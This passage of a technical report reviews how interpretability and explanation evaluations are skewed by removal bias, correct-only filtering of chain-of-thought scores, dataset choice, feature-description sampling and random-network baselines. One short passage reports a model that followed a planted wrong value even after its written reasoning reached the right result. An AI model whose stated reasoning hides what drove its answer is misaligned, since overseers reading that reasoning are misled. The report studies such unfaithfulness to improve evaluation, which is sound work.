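Keeping pixels also lets the mask leak the label, just as the bird's outline does. Adjusting only the final layer probably limits this, because the rest of the network can't learn to recognize outlines, though it may already respond to some of them. Integrated Gradients also gives black pixels no importance when the baseline is black, so the top 10% on MNIST will consist of the digit's strokes. A map of the brightest pixels, which needs no network, might do nearly as well. Cai and colleagues compared the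 methods with random pixels but not with such a map.

On the Swin transformer, Integrated Gradients scored barely better than random. Cai and colleagues suggest that features may cancel out along the straight path from the baseline to the image. For example, the function (x₁ − x₂)² stays at zero along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so neither input gets any credit, even though changing either one alone would change the output. The variant with added noise departs from the straight path and scored 30.1, which fits this explanation.

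### Removal that favours one class

Tests that leave the network unchanged avoid all these codes, but their results still depend on how it responds to unfamiliar inputs. Such inputs often push its predictions towards a particular class, a distortion called missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) includes a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classified as "tumour". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed the prediction to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. LIME and SHAP rely on the network's predictions for such altered inputs, so this bias affects the explanations as well as the tests.

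Missingness bias compares how often the network predicts each class c on altered inputs, p′, with how often it does so on clean ones, p:

$$\text{Bias} = \sum_c p'_c \log \frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

If a network classifies half of the clean scans as "tumour" but only 10% of the altered ones, the bias is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The bias is 0 if the proportions stay the same, even if equal numbers of scans switch from "tumour" to "healthy" and from "healthy" to "tumour".

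Such a lean makes removal scores depend on the class. The following invented figures show how far the probability of the predicted class falls after a test removes a fifth of the scan:

| Predicted class | Random removal | Removal guided by the explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Healthy | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The explanation beats random removal by the same amount in both classes. But with the same method and network, its average score is 0.49 if 80% of the test scans are in the tumour class and 0.16 if 20% are. Reporting each class separately, with random removal as a baseline for each, would prevent false comparisons between test sets with different proportions of tumour scans.

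Sridhar and colleagues tried to correct the network itself with MCal, a method that adds a small linear layer after the network's output and trains it so that the prediction for an altered input matches the network's prediction for the clean one. The layer adds only six parameters to a network with two classes. They recommend fitting a separate layer for each proportion of hidden features, because the bias grows as more of the input is hidden. They compared MCal with alternatives such as different fill-in values, retraining, and networks with built-in support for missing inputs, using eight medical datasets of images, text and tables.

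MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did, with a small fraction of the computation. Retraining left a bias of 0.0007 on brain scans and 0.02 to 0.03 on the other two image collections, but 0.15 to 0.17 on medical exam questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B. Built-in support for missing values sometimes made the bias worse, as it did for XGBoost, a decision-tree method, on two of the tables. MCal did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs, but it needs the network's raw output scores, which companies that sell access to a language model may not provide.

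The team also reports that after the correction, the regions that LIME and SHAP highlighted in brain scans came closer to preserving the prediction on their own. MCal is trained to keep the output the same when parts of the input are missing, which probably accounts for some of that improvement. If a random mask covers the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer, but the training pushes the output back towards "tumour". The correction may therefore hide some of the changes that a removal test is supposed to measure. The explanation also now describes the network together with the added layer, so it is faithful to what a hospital uses only if the hospital uses the corrected version.

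## How the choice of cases, data and models changes the result

In the brain-scan example, the average removal score depended on the share of tumour scans in the test, even when the method and network stayed the same. Researchers change this mix when they leave cases out, commonly by scoring explanations only where the model answered correctly. They also choose which collection of texts or images to test on, and often choose one model out of many. These are choices between whole inputs, datasets and models, unlike the choice of features within one input, which can give away its label.

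### The selection gap

For each case, let A be 1 if the explanation is faithful and 0 if it is not. Let C be 1 if the researcher keeps the case and 0 if the researcher drops it. The average of A over all cases is E[A], and the average over the kept cases is E[AC]/P(C = 1). Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, subtract one from the other to get the selection gap:

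$$\Delta = \frac{E[AC]}{P(C = 1)} - E[A]$$

Putting both terms over P(C = 1) turns the numerator into E[AC] − E[A] × P(C = 1), which is the covariance of A and C. The gap is therefore

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}$$

The covariance Cov(A, C) is positive if the researcher keeps faithful cases more often than unfaithful ones, and P(C = 1) is the share of cases kept. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds regardless of why A and C are related.

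Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard cases. The model answers 90% of the easy cases correctly and explains 80% of them faithfully. It answers 30% of the hard cases correctly and explains 40% of them faithfully. Within each group, correctness and faithfulness are unrelated.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Correct answers | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Faithful explanations | 80 | 40 | 120 |
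| Correct and faithful | 72 | 12 | 84 |

Over all cases, 120 of 200 explanations (60%) are faithful. Among the correct answers, 84 of 120 (70%) are faithful. The covariance between correctness and faithfulness is 0.42 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.06, and dividing it by 0.6, the share of cases kept, gives the gap of 10 percentage points. Keeping only correct answers doesn't change the share of faithful explanations within the easy cases or within the hard cases. The overall share rises because three quarters of the correct answers come from easy cases, compared with half of all cases.

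The same gap can also be written in terms of the cases that the researcher drops:

$$\Delta = P(C = 0)\,\big[P(A = 1 \mid C = 1) - P(A = 1 \mid C = 0)\big]$$

Here the model gets 80 cases wrong, and 36 of those explanations (45%) are faithful. Leaving these cases out raises the score by 0.4 × (70 − 45) = 10 points. Katakam's tests on artificial tables left out between 8% and 16% of cases, so by the same formula, even a 50-point difference between kept and dropped cases would have moved the score by at most 8 points.

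The gap can be negative, and the formula works for any yes-or-no score. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, keeping only the findings that a network had detected raised the Stanford hit rate for DenseNet-121 and lowered it for the transformer, which widened the difference between them from 17 to 54 percentage points. Part of that increase may be because the filter left each network with a different set of findings.

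### Difficulty and shortcuts

The gap in the example with easy and hard cases comes from difficulty confounding, in which difficulty affects both correctness and faithfulness. A researcher who knows how hard each case is can remove this bias by comparing correct and incorrect answers separately among easy cases and among hard cases. In the example, correct and incorrect answers are equally faithful within each group.

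A second mechanism works even when all the cases are equally hard. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and readers often take this text as an explanation of the answer. Suppose a model relies on its written reasoning for half of all questions, which always leads to a correct answer. Independently, it has a shortcut, such as a remembered answer, for half of the questions. Of 100 questions, the model then has both routes for 25, only the reasoning for 25, only the shortcut for 25 and neither for 25. It gets the 25 with neither route wrong and the other 75 right.

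The model relies on its reasoning in 50% of all 100 questions, but in 67% of the 75 it answers correctly, because keeping only correct answers drops 25 questions on which it did not rely on its reasoning. This filter also creates a link between using reasoning and having a shortcut. Among the correct answers, the model always relied on its reasoning when there was no shortcut, but only half the time when there was one. Statisticians call this collider bias, because two separate causes collide in the variable that decides which cases are kept. Sorting the questions by difficulty would not remove it.

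Collider bias can in theory reverse a ranking of models. Pan and Pan describe two hypothetical models that rely on their reasoning in 45% and 70% of cases. Among correct answers alone, the figures become 50% and 31%. This reversal depends on the odd assumption that reasoning without a shortcut succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. When they raised that rate to one in ten, only 3 of the 39,999 hypothetical models they compared with the 70% model still produced a reversal.

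### Four models on arithmetic problems

Pan and Pan inspected 18 papers on written reasoning and related tests to see which cases each score covered. Arcuschin and colleagues and Bogdan and colleagues each limited one analysis to correct answers and selected cases differently in another. Tutek and colleagues kept questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. Chen and colleagues kept questions on which a hint led the model to switch to the hinted answer. The scores in other papers covered all the reasoning collected. The 18 papers are not a random sample, so the review cannot show how common it is to score only correct answers.

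To measure the gap, the two researchers needed problems where they could score the model's response to a change even if its original answer was wrong. They generated arithmetic problems in which later steps use earlier values, and used a program to calculate the right answers. They then changed one intermediate value in each problem and recalculated the answer with the program. For example, if a = 3 + 4, b = a × 2 and c = b − 5, the answer is 9. Changing a to 10 makes the answer 15. The model counts as faithful on a problem if it gives the new right answer, and the filter keeps the problem if the model answered the original correctly.

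| Model | Problems | Correct | Faithful, all | Faithful, correct only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

All four gaps are positive, but two of the intervals include zero. Across the four runs combined, the odds of passing the edited problem were about 1.7 times as high after a correct original answer as after a wrong one. Without GLM-5.3, the association was much weaker but still significant (p = 0.025). Two more models answered every problem correctly, so their gap had to be zero.

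The faithfulness score is less convincing than the algebra. The test gave the model the edited problem as a fresh prompt, without altering its written reasoning for the original. To count as faithful, the model only had to solve a second, closely related arithmetic problem. A model that can handle short problems but not long ones will tend to pass or fail both versions, regardless of how its written reasoning relates to its answers. The 7.4 points are therefore good evidence that a correctness filter raises a score that depends on ability, but weaker evidence about faithfulness. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* that training a model to improve on one faithfulness measure does not reliably improve it on others, so other measures may also behave differently here.

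### How much of the gap is difficulty?

Pan and Pan used the number of operations that they could edit in a problem, D, as a rough measure of difficulty. The covariance splits exactly into a part between the groups and a part within them:

$$\text{Cov}(A, C) = \text{Cov}\big(E[A \mid D],\, E[C \mid D]\big) + E\big[\text{Cov}(A, C \mid D)\big]$$

In the invented example, the whole gap lies between the easy and hard groups. The results for GLM-5.3 are more mixed:

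| Operations | Problems | Correct | Faithful, all | Faithful, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 75% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| 2 | 104 | 66% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| 3 | 232 | 56% | 37.9% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 223 | 51% | 42.6% | 49.6% |
| 7 | 100 | 42% | 32.0% | 40.5% |
| 8 | 123 | 36% | 41.5% | 50.0% |
| 11 | 103 | 30% | 55.3% | 61.3% |

Differences between these groups account for 3.1 of the 7.4 points, or 42.8% of the gap (interval 27% to 69%). The other 4.2 points lie within the groups and have no established cause. Some of that remainder may still reflect difficulty, which the number of operations measures imperfectly. Problems with 11 operations had the lowest accuracy but a higher faithfulness score than those with three to eight. When the researchers grouped the same problems by how far the edit moved the right answer, the share between groups fell to 26.6%. For DeepSeek-v4-flash, grouping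 by number of operations gave a share of 21.9%, but the interval of −39% to 112% is too wide to be useful.

How missing answers are counted also affects the gap. GLM-5.3 gave no readable answer to 72 of the edited problems, and Pan and Pan counted these as unfaithful. In 41 of the 72, the original answer was wrong, so the rule lowered the score for all cases more than the score for correct ones. Dropping the missing answers reduces the gap from 7.36 to 7.14 points for GLM-5.3 and from 5.95 to 5.15 for DeepSeek-v4-flash. These changes are small, but the interval for DeepSeek-v4-flash began at 0.2, so it would probably include zero if the missing answers were dropped.

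The collider explanation is still untested. The problems included a suggested answer, correct about 70% of the time, that a model could copy instead of calculating. A detector found no copying in the main runs, although it would miss a model that copied a correct suggestion without mentioning it. Pan and Pan also calculated the gap that a simple version of the shortcut theory would predict for each model. The predicted gaps were 6 to 12 times the observed ones, and for DeepSeek-v4-flash the theory required a negative probability.

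A small follow-up shows that testing only correct answers could hide shortcuts if models took them. When the researchers told DeepSeek-v4-pro to rely on a wrong value described as "definitive", it gave that value as its answer in all 12 problems they could score. A correct-only test would have dropped all 12. In one case, the written reasoning reached the right result before the model substituted the suggested value, so a reader of the reasoning would have expected a different answer. Pan and Pan have published the totals for their experiments but not the models' responses, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but not the scoring.

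### When a correct-only score is legitimate

A score based only on correct answers is legitimate if the researcher reports it as such. Someone who wants to know which steps lead a model to the right answer has to study right answers. Wrong answers may also be impossible to score, because outside artificial tasks there is rarely a program that can calculate how the answer should change after an edit.

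Even where such a program exists, the score is hard to interpret for wrong answers. The four models passed between 38% and 51% of the edited problems whose originals they had got wrong. Pan and Pan suggest this might reflect partial faithfulness or coincidence. They recommend that researchers use every case if all can be scored, and otherwise state the condition for including a case.

Even when the condition is stated, only people who know whether it is met can use the result. A doctor reading a diagnosis and its explanation does not yet know whether the diagnosis is correct, so in the example with easy and hard cases, the right figure for that doctor is 60%. The figure is 70% only once somebody has confirmed the diagnosis, and 45% if it turns out to be wrong.

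### One neuron in three collections of text

The choice of data can change the content of an explanation as well as its score. To find out what a neuron in a language model represents, researchers often run many sentences through the model and read the ones that activate the neuron most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this with 624,712 sentences from four collections in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). For neuron 221 in BERT's final layer, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with the date of an event, and those from novels described a character taking an object out of a pocket or bag. A researcher who used only one collection would have formed a clear but probably wrong idea of what the neuron does.

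The researchers then showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how each set was chosen. Some sets contained the top sentences for one of 25 neurons. Others contained the top sentences for one of 33 random directions, which are random mixtures of all the neurons and are not expected to stand for a concept. The remaining 29 sets contained sentences picked at random. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

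The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the intervals run from about 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 6% to 31% for random sentences. The data therefore clearly separate top sentences from random ones, but show no difference between neurons and random directions.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the fact that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. The four collections of sentences also occupy different regions, so each supplies different neighbours. Annotators contributed too, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

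Some directions seemed to keep a meaning across all four collections. The researchers checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for 1.9% in all four. Most of the regularities in one collection therefore failed to carry over to all the others.

One precaution is to draw examples from a mix of datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next word, using examples from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. The paper argues that these neurons should behave more consistently than those in BERT, and that a pattern is more meaningful when its examples come from at least two of the smaller datasets. It acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron's highest activations all came from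 one kind of text.

### Labelled images that supply the concepts

Explanations of image models in terms of concepts such as "bed" or "sky" have a similar problem. To produce them, a researcher runs the model on a probe dataset, a collection of images in which people have labelled the concepts, and relates the model's behaviour to the labels. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied the same methods to the same scene-recognition model with two different probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

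With the ADE20k dataset, the main concepts behind the answer "hockey arena" included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink", but with the Pascal dataset they were "plaything" and "road". For a cornfield, "dog" was among the top concepts with Pascal but not with ADE20k. A second method, NetDissect, labels individual neurons with the concept that activates them. Its labels for 60 of 123 neurons were very different between the two datasets, including one neuron labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

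A neuron might respond to both pool tables and horses, in which case both labels would be right but incomplete. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this and found that a neuron's score for the other dataset's concept was usually below the cut-off for a match. Some of the differences arise simply because these methods can only name concepts that somebody has labelled. The datasets also differ in content. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, so a weak link between dogs and cornfields is more likely to show up in Pascal.

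The team also used TCAV, the concept method from the study of dog classifiers, to find directions inside the network for 32 concepts, and compared the directions found with ADE20k and Pascal. The average similarity between the two directions for the same concept was only 0.078, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Each direction still identified its concept well on its own dataset. A network with many dimensions can contain several different directions that pick out the same images, so low similarity is weaker evidence of disagreement than the neuron labels are. Comparing the directions from two random halves of one dataset would show how much they vary without any change in content.

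Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. This is sensible for describing what the model usually does, but a hospital that has bought a model trained elsewhere would also need to probe it with its own scans.

### Descriptions based on the strongest examples

Researchers who study language models have largely switched from studying neurons to studying the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers hope it represents a single concept. These features are different from the input features discussed elsewhere in this report. Usually, one language model writes a description of each feature from example texts, and another checks whether the description predicts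 where the feature is active.

According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), most earlier methods concentrated on the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 passages, and the description "recipes" fits all 20 of the strongest but only 600 overall. Testing it on only those 20 passages gives a score of 100%, compared with 60% on all 1,000.

Several recent papers sample more widely. *DECODE* (2026) divides a feature's activations into four levels of strength and takes five examples from each. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quarter of the range. It then tests the feature's description on separate articles, including texts that activate a similar feature but not the one described. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also includes texts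 in which the feature is inactive, and asks a language model to predict how strongly each text activates the feature.

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) still follows the older practice of describing each feature from its top examples, using at most five, and then tests the description on new positive examples and random negative ones. Sampling across all activation strengths does not solve the problem in BERT if every example comes from the same kind of text.

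These examples all start from texts that activate the feature, so they cannot show which similar texts fail to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features whose descriptions had scored at least 0.9, 82 were activated by half or fewer of their new texts, including 23 that were activated by a fifth or fewer.

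The new texts that failed to activate a feature do not seem to have failed because they were poor imitations. People who did not know where each text came from judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the feature.

The 82 features are only 6% of those with good descriptions, which is fairly reassuring, but the study has its own selection problem. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept the 2,061 that had at least 15 examples in two million tokens and stayed active when the examples were shortened. They acknowledge that these criteria may favour simpler features. Rare features and those that depend on a long context could have a much higher rate of misses.

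### The luck of the draw

Even with a fixed rule for choosing examples, chance affects which features appear easy to interpret. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and they regard 0.75 as good. These are the results for detection, the most stable of their four scoring methods, in which a language model uses the description to pick out the texts that activate the feature:

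| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Average scores can hide changes in the scores of individual features. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, while the scores of individual features rose and fell. With three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would produce. A researcher who picks the top ten for closer study may therefore be choosing features that scored well by luck.

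The procedure also affected the scores more than the type of sparse autoencoder did, even though researchers often use these scores to compare types. The type accounted for at most 11% of the variation, and in the case where it reached 11%, the collection of texts accounted for 50%.

van der Ben and colleagues note that a feature can legitimately score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code, because it may represent something found in only one of them. That explanation does not work well for the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text, between which the top ten features also overlapped less than chance would predict. But each collection in the study contained only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, less than a sixth of what Tian and colleagues used. Many features may have had few examples to draw from, so larger collections might give steadier scores.

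### Equally accurate models

So far the model has been given and the researcher has chosen the cases. An analyst who builds a model can also choose among several that predict equally well, and their explanations may differ. Suppose two scales always show the same weight x, and a risk score is equal to that weight. The analyst could use the first scale, the second, or the average of the two:

$$f_1 = x_1, \qquad f_2 = x_2, \qquad f_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2)$$

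If both scales read 10 and the baseline is 0, Integrated Gradients assigns the scales 10 and 0 in the first model, 0 and 10 in the second, and 5 and 5 in the third. All three explanations are faithful to their models, and testing predictions on the available data cannot distinguish the models. It would therefore be a mistake to report any one explanation as a fact about which scale matters.

Researchers call such a group of good models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, gives an example with 10,000 simulated credit scores, calculated from a known formula with four independent features. Li trained five kinds of model, all with low error, and used SHAP to measure each feature's average contribution:

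| Feature | True formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | Multi-layer perceptron | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| Credit history | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Share of credit used | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Late payments | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

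For the support vector machine and the convolutional network, late payments matter more than the share of credit used, the reverse of the true order. Li takes the differences between models as a reason not to rely on any single explanation. The example seems to support that conclusion only weakly, because the two features are almost equally important in the formula and the top two features are the same in all five models. The features are also independent, so a model cannot use one in place of another, as it could with the two scales.

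### Choosing a model for its explanation

An analyst with an interest in the result could search for an accurate model whose explanation suits them. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) named this search after p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses and reporting only those with a significant result. A lender, for example, might want a model that appears not to depend on a protected characteristic. Each decision, such as which type of model to use or how to treat missing values, could be defensible on its own.

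Sharma and colleagues tested how easy this would be on 23 standard datasets. For each one, they trained a random forest with default settings and found its most important feature according to SHAP. They then spent one hour running software that automatically builds and compares models, and looked only at models more accurate than the random forest. For about a third of the datasets, the feature stayed in the top three for all of these models, and for roughly another third, it fell out of the top three for almost all of them.

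In the second group, the search was hardly necessary. If nearly every better model ranks the feature lower, the random forest's explanation is the unusual one. The middle group is more worrying because the choice of model decides the answer. On a heart disease dataset, height had a positive effect or none in most models, but the analyst could pick one of several more accurate models in which the effect was negative.

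A deliberate search is faster. When Sharma and colleagues had the software search for a model with both high accuracy and low importance for the top feature, it found one in 15 of the 23 datasets within an hour, and in 14 of those within six minutes. In a longer test on 92 features, 12 hours of searching by two methods found no suitable model for 20 of them.

Redundancy is the main reason for the difference. A model can ignore a feature without losing accuracy only if other features contain the same information, as with the two scales. Sharma and colleagues support this with simulations and conclude that if all features were independent, nobody could shift the SHAP values without changing the accuracy.

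Sharma and colleagues set a rather low standard for a defensible model, since it only has to beat a random forest with default settings. A reviewer might reasonably ask why the analyst did not report the most accurate model found. Reporting that model would leave much less room for choice. They also present no evidence that anyone has used X-hacking in practice. An analyst can also hide a feature's influence without changing the model, by choosing the reference sample that the explanation compares each case with.

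One proposed test for X-hacking is for a reviewer with access to the data to build many plausible models and plot a histogram of their explanations. A reported value far in the tail would be suspicious, but it would not prove intent, because an honest analyst who tried only one model could get it by chance. The reviewer must also decide which models count as plausible, and leaving out a reasonable type of model could make an ordinary explanation look extreme. Publishing the analysis plan in advance would help more, if the plan fixes the type of model and its settings before anyone has seen an explanation.

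## Do explanations of trained networks beat those of random networks?

A histogram of explanations from many plausible models can show that one explanation is unusual, but not whether the method would also have found something in a model that had learned nothing. A 2009 study tested brain scans for this problem by scanning a dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the test on the language model BERT, after replacing all its weights with random numbers.

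The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the random network and averaged the activations for each sentence. They then correlated each layer's main directions of variation with the sentences' sentiment, and some correlations had p-values below 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from a network's activations, also predicted sentiment better than chance. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

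As in the salmon study, the correlations come from running many tests without correcting for their number. The researchers omitted the correction on purpose, and they do not expect the correlations to survive one. The probe, by contrast, succeeds because even a random network turns each word into an arbitrary but consistent set of numbers, so the average over a sentence is a scrambled record of its words. The probe can learn from the labels which numbers go with words like "awful". The activations do contain information about sentiment, but the network only passed it on from the input.

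### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failures that researchers often group together as "fragility". One is estimation error, which comes from limited data, chance and missing corrections, as in the uncorrected correlations. Another is a mismatch between the measure and the claim, as when a researcher reports the probe's accuracy as evidence that the network works out sentiment. The accuracy only measures whether a classifier can read sentiment from the activations.

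Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Suppose a network flags a scan when exactly one of two markers is present, and all four combinations of markers are equally common. If an explanation can only add up a score for each marker, its best prediction is 0.5 for every scan, however many scans the researcher collects.

The remaining failure is non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit equally well. For example, the lesion and the hospital marker were each enough for a diagnosis. More data and the usual corrections reduce estimation error, and comparison with random networks exposes many cases where the measure does not match the claim, but neither approach helps much with non-identifiability.

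### The test, step by step

The comparison with random networks can be a formal test:

1. Run the whole analysis on the trained network and record a score, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Replace the network's weights with random numbers but keep its architecture.
3. Rerun the whole analysis on this random network, including the training of a new probe, and record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are scores for B random networks.
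5. Calculate the p-value:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T\}}{B + 1}$$

T is the score for the trained network, T_b is the score for random network b, and # counts the random networks that scored at least as high as the trained one.

The 1 in the numerator stands for the trained network. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be one of B + 1 random networks and would rank first by chance once in B + 1 times. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, barely below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one of the 20 matches the trained network, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.0099, and the result stays significant if up to four of them match the trained network.

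This test would detect the method that always highlighted the lesion. The method's agreement with the experts is 100% whatever the weights are, so every random network scores the same as the trained one and the p-value is 1.

Testing each of BERT's 12 layers separately creates the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the dead salmon study. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by 12, and a p-value can only reach the resulting 0.0042 with at least 239 random networks. Comparing the best layer's score in the trained network with the best layer's score in each random network requires only one test, so it needs fewer random networks.

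### What happened to the probes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. In another task, labelling words by part of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks, and they beat those by much less than they beat a baseline that always gives the most common label.

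BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The trained network's advantage over the random ones grew clearly towards the later layers, and a larger sample might have made it significant. But the sentiment result shows how misleading a comparison with guessing can be.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. The researchers randomised the network's layers but kept its trained embeddings, the numbers that first represent each token in the model. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location (an R² of about 0.45). After the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

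A difference of that size is certainly not chance, but it is small compared with the 0.45 already available before the first layer. This doesn't show that the model learned little geography, because training produced the embeddings too. Keeping the embeddings fixed tests only what the layers add. To test what the whole model learned, researchers would have to randomise the embeddings as well. They can also randomise a single block of the network, rotate its activations at random or use a partly trained version, each of which tests something different.

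### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained and random networks using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three randomised versions of each. In the first version, they redrew every weight at random with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In the second, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest. The third was the model before training. As a control, they gave the trained model new random numbers for each token every time it appeared, which removed any consistency in the input.

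A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers tested whether the descriptions predicted which tokens activated each feature. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider for the smallest model. This fits a 2023 finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated trained from random single-layer models. Karvonen and colleagues also found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones.

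Many of the descriptions for random networks were probably correct, because features in those networks tended to respond to one token or a few. A description such as "the word Tuesday" could be entirely accurate, but an accurate description is not evidence that the model learned a concept.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the two kinds of network. For each feature, they calculated what share p of its total activation fell on each distinct token, and took the entropy:

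$$H = -\sum_{t} p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight different words has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. High entropy alone does not show that a feature represents an abstract concept, because the control also had high entropy. Such a feature should respond to a variety of words, and its description should predict which ones.

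### Random networks keep structure from their inputs

One reply to these results is that a random network is not an empty one. Language itself is sparse, in the sense that any passage involves only a few of all the possible concepts. Suppose the activations x are a sum of a few concept directions. If the columns of D are the directions and z lists how active each concept is, with mostly zeros, then multiplying by a layer of random weights W gives

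$$x = Dz \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few concepts are active, so a sparse autoencoder may still find those concepts. This calculation leaves out the non-linear steps in real networks. When Heap and colleagues passed a standard set of word vectors through a small random network, the vectors became easier to reconstruct from a few features. The same happened to random noise, so the architecture may create some of the sparse structure as well as preserve it.

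This reply is correct, and it changes what the experiment proves. An autoencoder on a random network may faithfully describe a simple computation that passes on the structure of the text. The score can therefore be useless as evidence of learning even if the features are real. Heap and colleagues accept this, and do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

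### Randomising the autoencoder instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. They fixed the encoder at random values in one baseline and the decoder in another. In a third, the decoder directions started at random and could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

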